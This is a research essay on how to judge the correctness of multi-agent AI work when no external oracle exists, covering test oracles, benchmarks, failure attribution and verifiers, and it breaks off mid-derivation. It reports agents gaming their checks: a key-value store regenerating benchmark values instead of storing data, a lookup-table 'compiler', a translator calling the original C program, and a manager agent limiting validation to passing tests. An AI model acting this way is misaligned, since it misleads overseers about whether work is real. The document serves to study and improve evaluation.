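# Judging the Correctness of Multi-Agent AI Systems Without an External Oracle, and the Cost of Delayed Feedback

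## What would it take to call an AI system's work correct?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It can run a program, query a database or send a message, and it chooses its next step based on the results. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that work on one task and use each other's outputs. Companies and laboratories now give these systems software projects, research questions and business decisions, and for much of that work no one has correct answers to check the results against.

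Suppose a supermarket chain asks in January for a forecast of how much ice cream each of its shops will need from June to August. A planner agent splits the job into steps and chooses the data, a coder agent writes the forecasting program, and a reviewer agent reads the code and sends it back until it has no more objections. The chain's written order is the specification, the statement of what the work must do. It might ask for weekly figures for each shop, with an average error below 10% on last summer's sales. The ground truth is the right answer, determined independently of the system. Here it is the amount customers will want, which nobody knows in January.

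An oracle is any source that can be used to judge whether an output is correct. The reviewer agent can serve as one, and so can last summer's sales records, an experienced purchasing manager or the actual sales figures in August. An oracle is external if its verdicts do not depend on the judgment of the system under review or of similar models, so all of these except the reviewer agent are external. The feedback delay is the months between the delivery of the forecast and the first summer sales figures.

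The job is also an open-ended task, because many results would be acceptable and no reference answer exists to compare them with. One program may rely mainly on weather records and another on past promotions, and both may serve the chain well. The forecast can be scored against August's sales, but that score will not show whether a more cautious forecast would have suited the chain better.

### The test oracle problem

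Software testers have faced this difficulty for about half a century, and the word "oracle" comes from them. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden, as did Howden himself in 2008. Testing a program means giving it an input, observing what it does and deciding whether the behaviour is acceptable. Testers have automated much of the work of finding inputs, but judging the resulting behaviour has proved harder to automate. This is called the test oracle problem.

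In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the extreme case, "non-testable programs". In the wording that Barr and colleagues quote, these are "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", so nobody has a known answer to check them against. The ice cream forecast belongs to this class. Howden reports that Weyuker advised writing a second program, perhaps a simpler and slower one, and comparing the two.

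Weyuker also saw that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing website, gives the example of the cosine function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong. A forecast of minus forty tubs must also be wrong, because the number of tubs can't be negative.

Howden defined this asymmetry precisely. A necessity oracle can return "invalid" or "unknown" but never "valid", while a sufficiency oracle can return "valid" or "unknown". Suppose a program merges two sorted files into one. If the output's length differs from the sum of the input lengths, the program has failed, but if the lengths match, the output could still be wrong. If one input file is empty, the output must equal the other file, and a match proves the program right for that input. The length check is a partial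 oracle, meaning that it can expose errors but cannot establish that the work is correct. Even a crude partial oracle can be useful. Howden tried one on a program that totals financial records by account and that sometimes carried one account's subtotal over into the next. The oracle found the bug just by counting the reports the program produced, and Howden judged this approach simpler and cheaper for such programs than writing a second version.

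Barr and colleagues put the general idea into symbols. A test oracle D maps a test, meaning an input together with the behaviour that followed, to true or false, and it may have no verdict on some tests. Beside it they place a ground truth oracle G, which always gives the right answer and which nobody can know except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct:

D(a) ⇒ G(a)

D is complete if it accepts everything that is correct:

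G(a) ⇒ D(a)

In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by Cem Kaner, uses everyday names for the two resulting errors. An unsound oracle produces misses, in which a faulty program passes, and an incomplete oracle produces false alarms, in which a good program fails. For the supermarket chain, a false alarm means another round of work in January, which is less serious than losing a summer to a miss.

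The survey sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the kind of oracle they dealt with. In 317 of them, the oracle came from a formal specification. Another 245 derived one from other sources, such as the documentation, an older version of the program or, in metamorphic testing, relations that must hold between separate runs. A further 76 concerned faults that anyone can recognise without a specification, such as a crash. Only 56 addressed the situation in which no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. Yet Barr and colleagues observe that in most industrial testing, the tester has neither a formal specification nor an automated partial oracle, and must check the program's behaviour by hand. Most of the research covered cases in which something could replace human judgement, and open-ended work by agents often falls outside those cases.

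### Specification, intention and use

A "pass" from a tester conflates three questions: whether the work meets its specification, whether the specification matches what people want, and whether the work succeeded once people used it.

For the ice cream forecast, the answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no. Suppose the program comes within 8% of last summer's sales and so meets the specification. Sales records understate demand wherever stock ran out, so a program that reproduces them accurately will lead the chain to run out again. The chain asked for a forecast of sales but wanted one of demand. Even a program that forecasts demand can fail in July if a rival shop opens across the road.

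Answers to this question can differ widely, as a case from a UC Berkeley group that includes the computer scientist Ion Stoica shows. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a multi-agent system that builds key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. A planner agent proposes a design, a coder agent implements it, and a critic agent reads the test results and advises the planner on the next round. The group chose key-value stores partly because correctness looked easy to check, since a read must return exactly the bytes that the last write stored.

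After about twelve rounds without progress on a standard benchmark, the store's throughput rose roughly sixfold, and the store still passed its correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark computed every value from its key and a small seed, so the agents' program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. This let the entire workload fit in memory. The returned bytes always matched, although the store had never saved them. It would have lost real data such as a customer's invoice, which no formula can regenerate. The group then added test values with hidden randomness, tests that restart the store, and an auditor agent that searches the code for such tricks and writes new tests to catch them.

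Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same university with Stoica again among its authors, use the case to build a general account. They describe development as a loop in which an agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite, accepts it against the requirements R under an environment model M:

E(P, R, M) = pass

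R is the requirement as written. M, the model, is the set of assumptions about the conditions the software will meet, not an AI model. I, the intent of the people with a stake in the result, and W, the real world, are both outside the loop. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, and the model gap is the difference between M and W. A pass is evidence that P satisfies R under M, but users need P to satisfy I in W.

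Krentsel and colleagues find both gaps in the key-value store. The requirement gap is that nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply. The model gap is that the benchmark used predictable values, while real clients save arbitrary ones. One could dispute that both gaps exist, because the sample specification that Liu and colleagues print does require a read to return the last value written. A store that recomputes benchmark values instead of storing them breaks this rule as soon as a value is arbitrary, so better test data alone might have exposed the trick. Krentsel and colleagues hold that a better workload would still leave the storage requirement unwritten, and they recommend fixing both gaps. That seems safer, since a written requirement also guides the people who design the next benchmark.

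The same project had a plainer example of a missing requirement. One specification gave the store an "8 GB memory budget" but didn't ask for any memory to be left free, because its human author had assumed that any sensible design would do so. The first working system used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. Liu and colleagues added a field for headroom, and the same agent then left about 15% unused. The problem was easy to fix because the failure appeared within half a minute, whereas an unwritten requirement in the January forecast would come to light in July.

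Krentsel and colleagues distinguish both gaps from an evaluation gap, in which E accepts P although P breaks R under conditions that M already covers, usually because the tests missed those conditions. A sound formal proof can close an evaluation gap, but it cannot certify that R matches I, because much of what people want is tacit and they discover some of it only when they see a result. For example, a manager may realise only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund that large refunds need a person's approval. A proof also cannot certify that M matches W, because no reasoning inside M can reveal what M leaves out. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on agent-built software, reaches the same conclusion and assigns the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from the running software.

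This limit holds for open and changing systems, but not for a small enough task. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that must output (x + y) mod 256. A specification can state this requirement completely, and a test can check all 65,536 pairs of inputs. An adder that passes is correct in the full sense, but only in its arithmetic. Timing, power consumption and heat tolerance would each need their own requirement.

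Elsewhere, even a sound verdict that work is correct can later stop being true. The same paper describes a graphics processor program that passes its tests and runs well until a driver update leaves it with less memory and it crashes. The evaluator was right to accept that program, so a failure in use is weaker evidence than it looks that the original verdict was wrong.

### What each kind of oracle establishes

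The list below ranks oracles by how much their acceptance shows about whether work meets a specification, starting with the strongest. Later outcomes come last because they are evidence about success in use, which the other kinds don't measure.

1. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, and its acceptance establishes the stated theorem for every case the theorem covers. People still have to confirm that it is the theorem they meant. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports on researchers who compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its version in the proof language Lean, and who found that the Lean version in one case needed a stronger assumption and so established a weaker result.

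2. A reference program computes the answer by another route or preserves the behaviour of an older version. Agreement establishes that the two programs match on the inputs somebody tried, and any error that they share goes unseen.

3. A test suite establishes acceptable behaviour on the tested cases, and less than that if the builder could see them. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long coding tasks, records a "compiler" that an agent built as a 2,900-line table of stored answers: it scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones.

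4. An expert can compare the work with wishes that nobody wrote down, as the reviewer of the key-value store did. The verdict establishes that one informed person found the work good or bad, and it depends on where that person looks. A sixfold gain invited inspection, and a gain of 10% might not have.

5. Another AI model establishes only that a model found the work acceptable on the material it received. Extra reviewers with the same requirements and context can examine the code more closely, Krentsel and colleagues argue, without adding any evidence that the requirements match what people want.

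6. A later outcome establishes what happened in one stretch of real use. It can reveal a fault that every earlier check missed, but a good summer does not prove that the forecasting program will cope with the next one.

An oracle can rank high on this list without being external. If the coder agent writes its own tests, or an AI model translates the customer's order into the theorem for the proof checker, the result still depends on the judgment of the system under review. In January the supermarket chain can get a test on last summer's figures, a comparison with a simpler program, the purchasing manager's opinion and the reviewer agent's approval. The sales figures that show whether the system was right arrive in August, after the chain has bought the ice cream.

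## How does judging agents' work differ from grading a model's answer?

Suppose the supermarket chain's forecasting program crashes on every shop that opened after last summer, because it divides by last year's sales, which are zero for a new shop. The chain could test a model on this bug by giving it the code and a description of the fault and asking for a patch, which is a list of lines to change. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 bug reports from real software projects, grades such patches with two sets of tests, as the research group Epoch AI explains. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, while the "pass-to-pass" tests must pass on both. For the forecasting program, the first set would check that a new shop gets a forecast, and the second would check that older shops still get theirs. The grader receives only the patch and returns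 a pass or a fail.

Now suppose the chain gives the bug to its team of agents, which can log in to the ordering system. The planner agent reads the bug report, the coder agent edits the program, a tester agent tests it and the reviewer agent approves the change. A correct patch is only part of a good result. The new code must be running when the chain places its next order, so someone has to check the final state of the system. The agents may also have caused side effects, such as a trial order that the tester agent sent to the warehouse and never cancelled. The steps they took need checking too, because a reviewer agent that approves every patch unread will sometimes approve a good one. The run costs money, mostly for tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. A second run might produce a different patch at a different price. If the new shops receive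 no ice cream, the chain will also want to know which agent to fix.

Some side effects have nothing to do with the task. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, includes a case in which a framework for running agents caused a disk-full error on the machine that controlled them. A grader that read only the agents' answer would have missed the error.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

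Even when only the patch is judged, tests and people often disagree. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, covered 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR's staff read one randomly chosen submission per task and judged whether the project could accept it into the official code without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote working code that lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain.

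In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide what gets merged into their projects, to review 296 patches across three projects. Five AI models had written the patches for SWE-bench Verified, and most had already passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. To correct for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

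After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these patches had only style problems. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed outright failures.

The size of this gap is weak evidence about current models. The newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human developer would. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the style problems. However, the gap appeared in all three projects, so one strict maintainer can't explain it.

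OpenAI warns that tests taken from a real project may also be too strict, because they were written to confirm one particular change, not to accept every valid fix. METR checked for this error by showing the maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 bugs. In test oracle terms, this benchmark produced many misses and few false alarms.

### One success or every success

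A patch that satisfies the maintainers still leaves open what the same agents would do tomorrow. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a different run. Let p be the chance that one run succeeds, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is

p^k

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 99.999%, while the chance that all five succeed is 59%. The first figure matters when a good test can pick out the successful run. The second matters when a supermarket lets agents place an order every week and nobody checks the orders.

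*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, shows that a model that can solve a question may not solve it reliably. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar ones. The 18 models compared could solve nearly every question in at least one of several tries, but their results were often inconsistent when they were given the same question again or a slightly changed version. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little.

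The benchmark's questions have known answers, so it measures the models inside agents, not the agents' work. It probably understates the difficulty for a team of agents, which may call a model hundreds of times on one job and carry an early misreading into later steps. It also gives a reason to distrust demonstrations, because one good run is weak evidence of how the next fifty will go.

### Right answers from broken processes

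Even a long series of right answers does not show that the agents worked as their designers intended. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, gives an example in which three source agents pass reports to an aggregator agent, which chooses between two verdicts, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA with a weight of two each. Two others support DELTA with a weight of three each, but both are copies of one news agency story, and the system's rules count copies only once. BETA should therefore win by four to three.

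In one run, the step that decides which reports count admitted both copies of a report, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The system still answered BETA, because the aggregator's own instructions happened to repeat the rule about copies and it removed the duplicate itself. Anyone who scored this run only by its answer would have recorded a success and missed the earlier step's mistake.

To measure how often this can happen, Han had to know for certain which part of the system was at fault. Han froze each run just before the step in question and continued it from that point in three ways: unchanged, with one mechanism broken, and with the mechanism restored. Breaking one part and rerunning the whole system would not have been enough, because the source agents would write different reports the second time, and those could explain the difference in the answer. The experiment ran 72 problems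 with exactly known answers on each of four agent frameworks, which gave 288 runs with a fault, or 72 for each kind of mechanism.

| Mechanism | How Han broke it | Right answers despite the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Routing: who receives which information | Withheld a report that the aggregator needed | 0 of 72 |
| Admission: which reports count, and how much | Switched off the check on unverified reports, or counted copies separately | 43 of 72 |
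| State: what the system keeps in its shared memory | Skipped an update, or overwrote an accepted item | 0 of 72 |
| Action: how a decision becomes an act | Garbled the submission so that the system rejected it | 0 of 72 |

The three zeros are not very informative, because those faults made it impossible for the system to reach the right answer. The important result is that 43 of 72 runs ended correctly with the admission step broken, and that count is probably too low. Of the 29 runs that failed, 24 hit a 1,000-token limit before giving any answer. When Han replayed the runs with a limit of 65,536 tokens, 58 of the 72 ended correctly with the admission step still broken.

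A right answer doesn't show that every agent did its work correctly. In the BETA run, one agent made up for another's fault, though nobody had planned this safeguard. If an engineer later shortened the aggregator's instructions to save tokens, the old fault in the admission step could start to produce wrong answers, and the engineer would look for the cause in the wrong place. Because Han built the problems and the faults, the experiment shows that a broken process can still produce right answers, but not how often this happens in systems that companies use.

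Finding such a fault requires records of what happened inside the system. Han allows three verdicts on a mechanism. A violation is "supported" if every run that could have produced the records breaks the rule, "ruled out" if no such run breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. The public transcript of the BETA run is consistent with both a working and a broken admission step, so it justifies only "unknown", while the step's log shows whether it worked. A language model identified the broken mechanism in 26% of the 288 faulty runs when Han gave it only the public outputs, and in 63% with the internal records.

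Even with more records, the model often gave verdicts that the evidence did not support. Han deleted the decisive entries from 768 sets of records, which made "unknown" the right verdict, but the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of them. Instructions that spelled out what counts as evidence removed most of these errors, although many of the answers under those instructions were incomplete. The improvement carried over only partly to a system that other developers had built. When only irrelevant records were removed, the model with these instructions kept its verdict in all 287 valid cases on Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 cases on the other system.

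The reasoning that a model writes down as it works is a useful record. In the BETA run, Han could tell from it that the aggregator had removed the duplicate. But a model can leave steps out of its written reasoning, so if the aggregator hadn't mentioned the duplicate, Han could not have concluded that it missed the duplicate. Logs written by ordinary software, such as the list of reports that an admission step let through, don't have this weakness because they don't depend on a model's account of itself.

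### What went wrong, and which agent caused it

When a run fails openly, the system's maintainers need to know what kind of failure it was. The best-known classification is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification or system design, agents working at cross purposes, and verification failures. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in both successful and failed runs, reports that MAST's later edition covers 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks.

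Cemri and colleagues did not start from a list of expected failures. Experts read more than 150 records, each averaging over 15,000 lines, and named the problems as they found them. Three annotators then labelled the same records independently, and the group measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.24 in the first round, and they rewrote, split and merged the definitions until it reached 0.88. A model that labelled records with the finished definitions reached 0.77 against the experts, and 0.79 on systems and tasks not used to develop the list. These results show that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but a label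 could still name the wrong cause, since the annotators could all misread a run in the same way.

In the April 2025 edition, which covers just over 200 runs, 42% of the failures come from specification, 37% from problems between agents and 21% from verification. Verification failures include stopping too early, checking too little and checking wrongly. Better checking could prevent more than 21% of failures, because when a bad plan leads to a bad result, every check along the way has also missed the problem. The runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and the proportions may differ for current ones. Cemri and colleagues expect that stronger models alone will not be enough, since organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly structured.

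A failure mode still doesn't tell the supermarket chain which agent to repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this question into a benchmark named Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They first had to define blame. Let τ be the trajectory, the full record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take the action of agent i at step t, replace it with a correct one and let the rest of the run follow from there, which gives a new trajectory τ^(i,t). The action was a decisive error if

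Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the benchmark blames the earliest.

Three experts worked out the answers by reading the records, which took 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those by discussion. Language models did much worse. Reading the whole record at once worked best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while going through it step by step worked best for naming the step, with 14.2% accuracy. On the longest records, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

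Later work has raised these figures considerably. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts where the failure became visible and traces backwards which agent's output fed into which. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then considers at most four suspect steps and judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. On 58 failures of one hand-built system, the method identifies the right agent in 74.1% of cases and the right step in 32.8%. On 126 failures of automatically designed teams, which have much shorter records, the figures are 66.7% and 50.0%. The step results are well above random guessing, which finds the right step 4.2% and 19.1% of the time, but the lead over the previous best method on the hand-built system is only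 two of the 58 failures.

Some of the remaining error may come from the question itself, which assumes that each failure has one culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that assumption and introduces a benchmark in which several experts explain each failure separately. In the forecasting program's crash, for example, suppose the planner agent tells the coder agent to "stop the crash", the coder agent makes the program skip new shops, and the reviewer agent approves the patch without asking what those shops will sell. A better action by any one of them would have made the run succeed. Under the Who&When rule, the planner agent is to blame because it acted first, but the easiest repair may be to give the reviewer agent a test for new shops.

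### Verifiers that accept too much

Reading an agent's long records is slow, so developers often ask another model whether the agent succeeded. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on about 1,300 trajectories from agents that used websites and desktop programs. Scripts with direct access to the final state of each website or computer supplied the reference verdicts, so the comparison had an external oracle.

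The models accepted too many failed runs, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 94% of the successful runs but rejected only 55% of the failed ones. GPT-5, the best of the 14 set-ups compared, still accepted 22% of the failed runs. In one typical case, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product, put the first result in the basket and stopped, without comparing prices or paying. The verifier wrote a justification for calling this a success.

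Overall accuracy can hide how often a verifier approves failed work. On the desktop tasks, where the agent succeeded in 22% of its runs, one verifier accepted 97% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures. Out of 100 runs, it would accept about 21 of the 22 successes and 29 of the 78 failures, so most of the runs it accepted would be failures even though 71% of its verdicts were right. An approval is less reliable when the agent succeeds less often.

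Andrade and colleagues tried to correct the bias with step-by-step reasoning, detailed grading criteria and 28 versions of the scoring instructions, but all of these failed. Verifiers from a different company than the agent's model also showed the bias, which suggests that using a different model isn't enough to get an independent judgment. Taking the majority of several verdicts didn't help either. On failed website runs, a single verdict was right only 48% of the time on average, and voting is unlikely to help when the typical verdict is wrong.

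Changing the order of the verifier's work helped more. The verifier first sees only the task and the opening screen, and describes what a good run would look like. It then judges the actual run against that description. With this method, GPT-5 caught 87% of failures instead of 78%, while the share of good runs it accepted barely changed, from 86% to 85%. The two-step verifier also helped more when supervising an agent on the website tasks. It raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 54%, while the ordinary verifier raised it to 46%.

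How well a verifier judges also depends on the information it has. *MAS-Loop* (2026) compares judging a multi-agent system by its design (its roles, tools and connections) with judging it by how it ran. A small model trained for this kind of judging did worse than larger general models when it had only the design. When it also had the trajectory, the record of the run, it matched one of those models on one set of tasks and beat it on another, but used about four times as many tokens.

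*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has the verifier collect its own evidence. The system extracts the claims in a finished run, works out what must be true for each claim to hold, runs checks, and returns a verdict with the results. On 445 runs of a benchmark of command-line tasks, it matched the official verdict more often than the strongest ordinary model judge did. In one case, the benchmark had rewarded a program that violated the acceptance condition stated in the task, and the verifier produced an input that makes the program fail. A person can run the program on that input and see the failure without trusting the model that found it.

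### Checking each step along the way

If a final verdict comes too late or leaves out too much, a natural remedy is to check the agents' work as they go. Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MAS-ProVe* on six multi-agent systems, using competition mathematics and questions that require web searches. At each checkpoint, the system produced three possible continuations and a verifier chose which to keep. The verifier was a general model acting as judge, a reward model trained to score finished answers, or a process reward model trained to score intermediate steps. Checkpoints came either after each agent's output or after each full round of work.

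The checks had erratic effects. One system, in which agents debate each other, scored 74% on the 2024 mathematics problems without checks. It scored 81% when a judge checked each agent's output, but 73% when the same judge checked each full round. When a process reward model checked each agent's output, the score fell to 68%. On the web questions, one system fell from 19% to 10% when a process reward model checked each round. Another system gained eight points on the mathematics problems, but its scores over three repetitions had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the gain may be due to chance.

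General judges did best in 24 of 36 comparisons. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that the reward models did worse because they had not been trained on the work of several agents. Giving the judge more information did not reliably help. Judging worked about as well with only the current step as with the full history. For the system with the longest records, the full history took about 8,800 tokens per question, and a summary of about 650 tokens gave slightly better results on the mathematics problems.

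Where checking helped, it mostly made the systems more consistent. Problems that a system had solved in one or two of three attempts became ones it solved every time. Even with the best verifier, a system rarely became reliable on problems it had failed in all three attempts. The verifier can only choose among the continuations the agents produce, so when all three are wrong, the system continues from a wrong one.

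## Which checks work when nobody knows the right answer?

Human and model reviewers give opinions about a piece of work. Some tasks also allow a firmer check, because a program can test whether an answer obeys a required rule even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, the cosine of a real number must lie between -1 and 1, so an answer of 4.2 must be wrong. Better rules can also expose wrong answers that look plausible.

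### Running the same program twice

Suppose a program computes sines, and the tester doesn't know the sine of 1.234. The tester runs the program on 1.234 and then on π − 1.234. Since sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, the two outputs must agree, apart from rounding. If they differ by more than that, at least one is wrong. This method is called metamorphic testing, and the equation is a metamorphic relation, a property that connects the outputs of two or more runs.

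Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in a 1998 technical report, now available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They derived new inputs from tests that a program had apparently passed, to look for errors those tests had missed. Because the method needs no oracle for individual outputs, it also works after release, when the inputs come from users. It requires someone who knows the subject well enough to state the relations.

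If a program's outputs break a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, the program has a fault, but satisfying the relation proves little. For example, a sine program that returned 0.5 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. Also checking sin(−x) = −sin x would expose that program, but one that always returned 0 would satisfy both relations.

The supermarket chain can test its forecasting program in the same way. If it shuffles the order of the shops in the input file, every shop's forecast should stay the same. The right result is less clear if the chain raises the expected temperature by five degrees. Ice cream sales usually rise with the temperature, but people may stay at home in extreme heat. A tester who expected hotter weather to always raise the forecast would get false alarms from a good program.

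### Checking an answer without recomputing it

For some problems, checking an answer is much cheaper than finding it. Suppose a program multiplies two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, and returns a matrix C. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test of whether C is right. The tester picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r:

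A(Br) = Cr

If C is the correct product, the two sides always match. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. Fix every entry of r except the j-th. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by exactly the non-zero number in D, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one trial with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent trials with probability at most

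(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers, while twenty trials take about 60 million.

This guarantee covers every wrong product, even one from a program designed to deceive, as long as the program can't predict r. The agents that built the key-value store exploited predictable test data, and a tester who reused the same r would let agents exploit this check in a similar way.

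In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checking. A checker for a function f receives a program P, an input x and a number k that sets how certain the verdict must be. It must accept if P is correct on all inputs and reject if P(x) is wrong, in each case with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k). The checker may run P on other inputs it chooses.

For example, suppose a program reports that two networks of points and lines differ in more than the names of their points, and a checker has to test this without comparing the networks itself. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks do differ, a correct program will always give the right answer. If they differ only in their names, the program can't tell which one the checker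 picked, so it has only a 1/2 chance of giving the expected answer in each round.

When such a checker accepts an output, that is strong evidence that the output is correct. The program may still fail on other inputs, and the check does not show that a matrix product was the right thing to compute.

Other checks cover only the answers that the system proposed. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, describes a mathematics problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. A system proposed only 2, and a verifier that substituted 2 into the problem accepted it. Let P(x) mean that x solves the problem, and let C now be the set of proposed solutions. The verifier had established the first of these statements, while a user would probably assume the second as well:

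every c in C satisfies P(c)

every x that satisfies P(x) is in C

Trying more values would not settle the second statement, because a missing solution could lie between the values tried. Yin had a symbolic solver compute all the solutions and compare them with the proposed set. The same problem arises if the chain asks agents to list every shop that ran out of ice cream last July. Stock records can confirm each shop on the list, but someone has to search the remaining records to check that none is missing.

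A good checker can also be given the wrong problem. Yin built an agent that split problems into parts and passed them to a verifier that had passed all 42 of its own test cases. The agent solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model alone solved all 20 each time. The model often split the problems badly, so the verifier correctly checked the wrong parts. This was a small experiment with one system, but teams of agents that divide their work run the same risk.

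### Comparing the work with an older program

When no quick check exists, a tester can run two programs on the same inputs and investigate every difference. This is called differential testing. An older program that already does the job is often the easiest one to compare with.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, used this method to supervise a multi-agent system called Reboot. Reboot translated six interpreters from C into Rust, a language whose safe form rules out many memory errors. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in another language. The agents first cut each C program down to a minimal version, translated that, and then restored the features step by step, with tests at every stage. One agent translated, a second ran the tests, a third reviewed the code and a manager agent directed them.

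The manager sees only what a worker agent reports, which may be false. Wang and colleagues list what can lie behind each report:

| Worker's report | If the report is true | If the report is false | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The bug needs a major redesign | The agent is unwilling to go on | The manager suggests a next step |
| More work needed | More tests pass after each attempt | The agent repeats itself without progress | The manager lets it continue or suggests a next step |
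| Done | All tests pass and the code review is clean | Tests fail or are missing | Other agents run the tests and review the code |
| Infeasible | Safe Rust has no equivalent | An alternative exists | A person decides |

The system also turns to a person when a worker keeps repeating the same report without making progress, for example by claiming to be done without addressing the problems the validator flagged.

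All six translations passed every test that the agents had. Wang and colleagues had also prepared tests that the agents never saw, taking the expected outputs from the C programs. The translations passed between 62% and 92% of these tests. The provided tests also did not reveal large differences between translations. For a JavaScript interpreter, the group compared the full method with one that translated the whole program at once. Both translations passed all 187 provided tests. On 9,853 tests from the official JavaScript suite, all of which the C version passes, the full method's translation passed 84% and the whole-program translation passed 36%. Each figure comes from a single run, so another attempt could give a different gap.

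When the agents had to translate the largest interpreter in one piece, the translator agent at first called the original C program instead of translating it. This gives the right output on every input, so someone has to read the code to catch it. In a second attempt, the manager agent told the validator to check only the tests that already passed. The system had started a fresh manager as a double check, but that manager gave the same instruction. The comparison with the C program is an external oracle only if the agents can't choose which comparisons to run.

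An older program can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues put 20 known security flaws back into the JavaScript interpreter and had Reboot translate it. The translation removed 14 of them, turned four into less dangerous failures and kept two. Matching the C program exactly on the inputs that trigger such flaws would have been a defect. A difference between two programs shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the specification allows both results, and someone still has to find out which is the case.

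### Comparing programs that people wrote independently

If no older program exists, several programmers can each write one from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the majority output counts as correct. Engineers have proposed this method, called N-version programming, for safety-critical software. It works best if the versions fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand should then both fail on only one input in a million.

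Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

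The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be their failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

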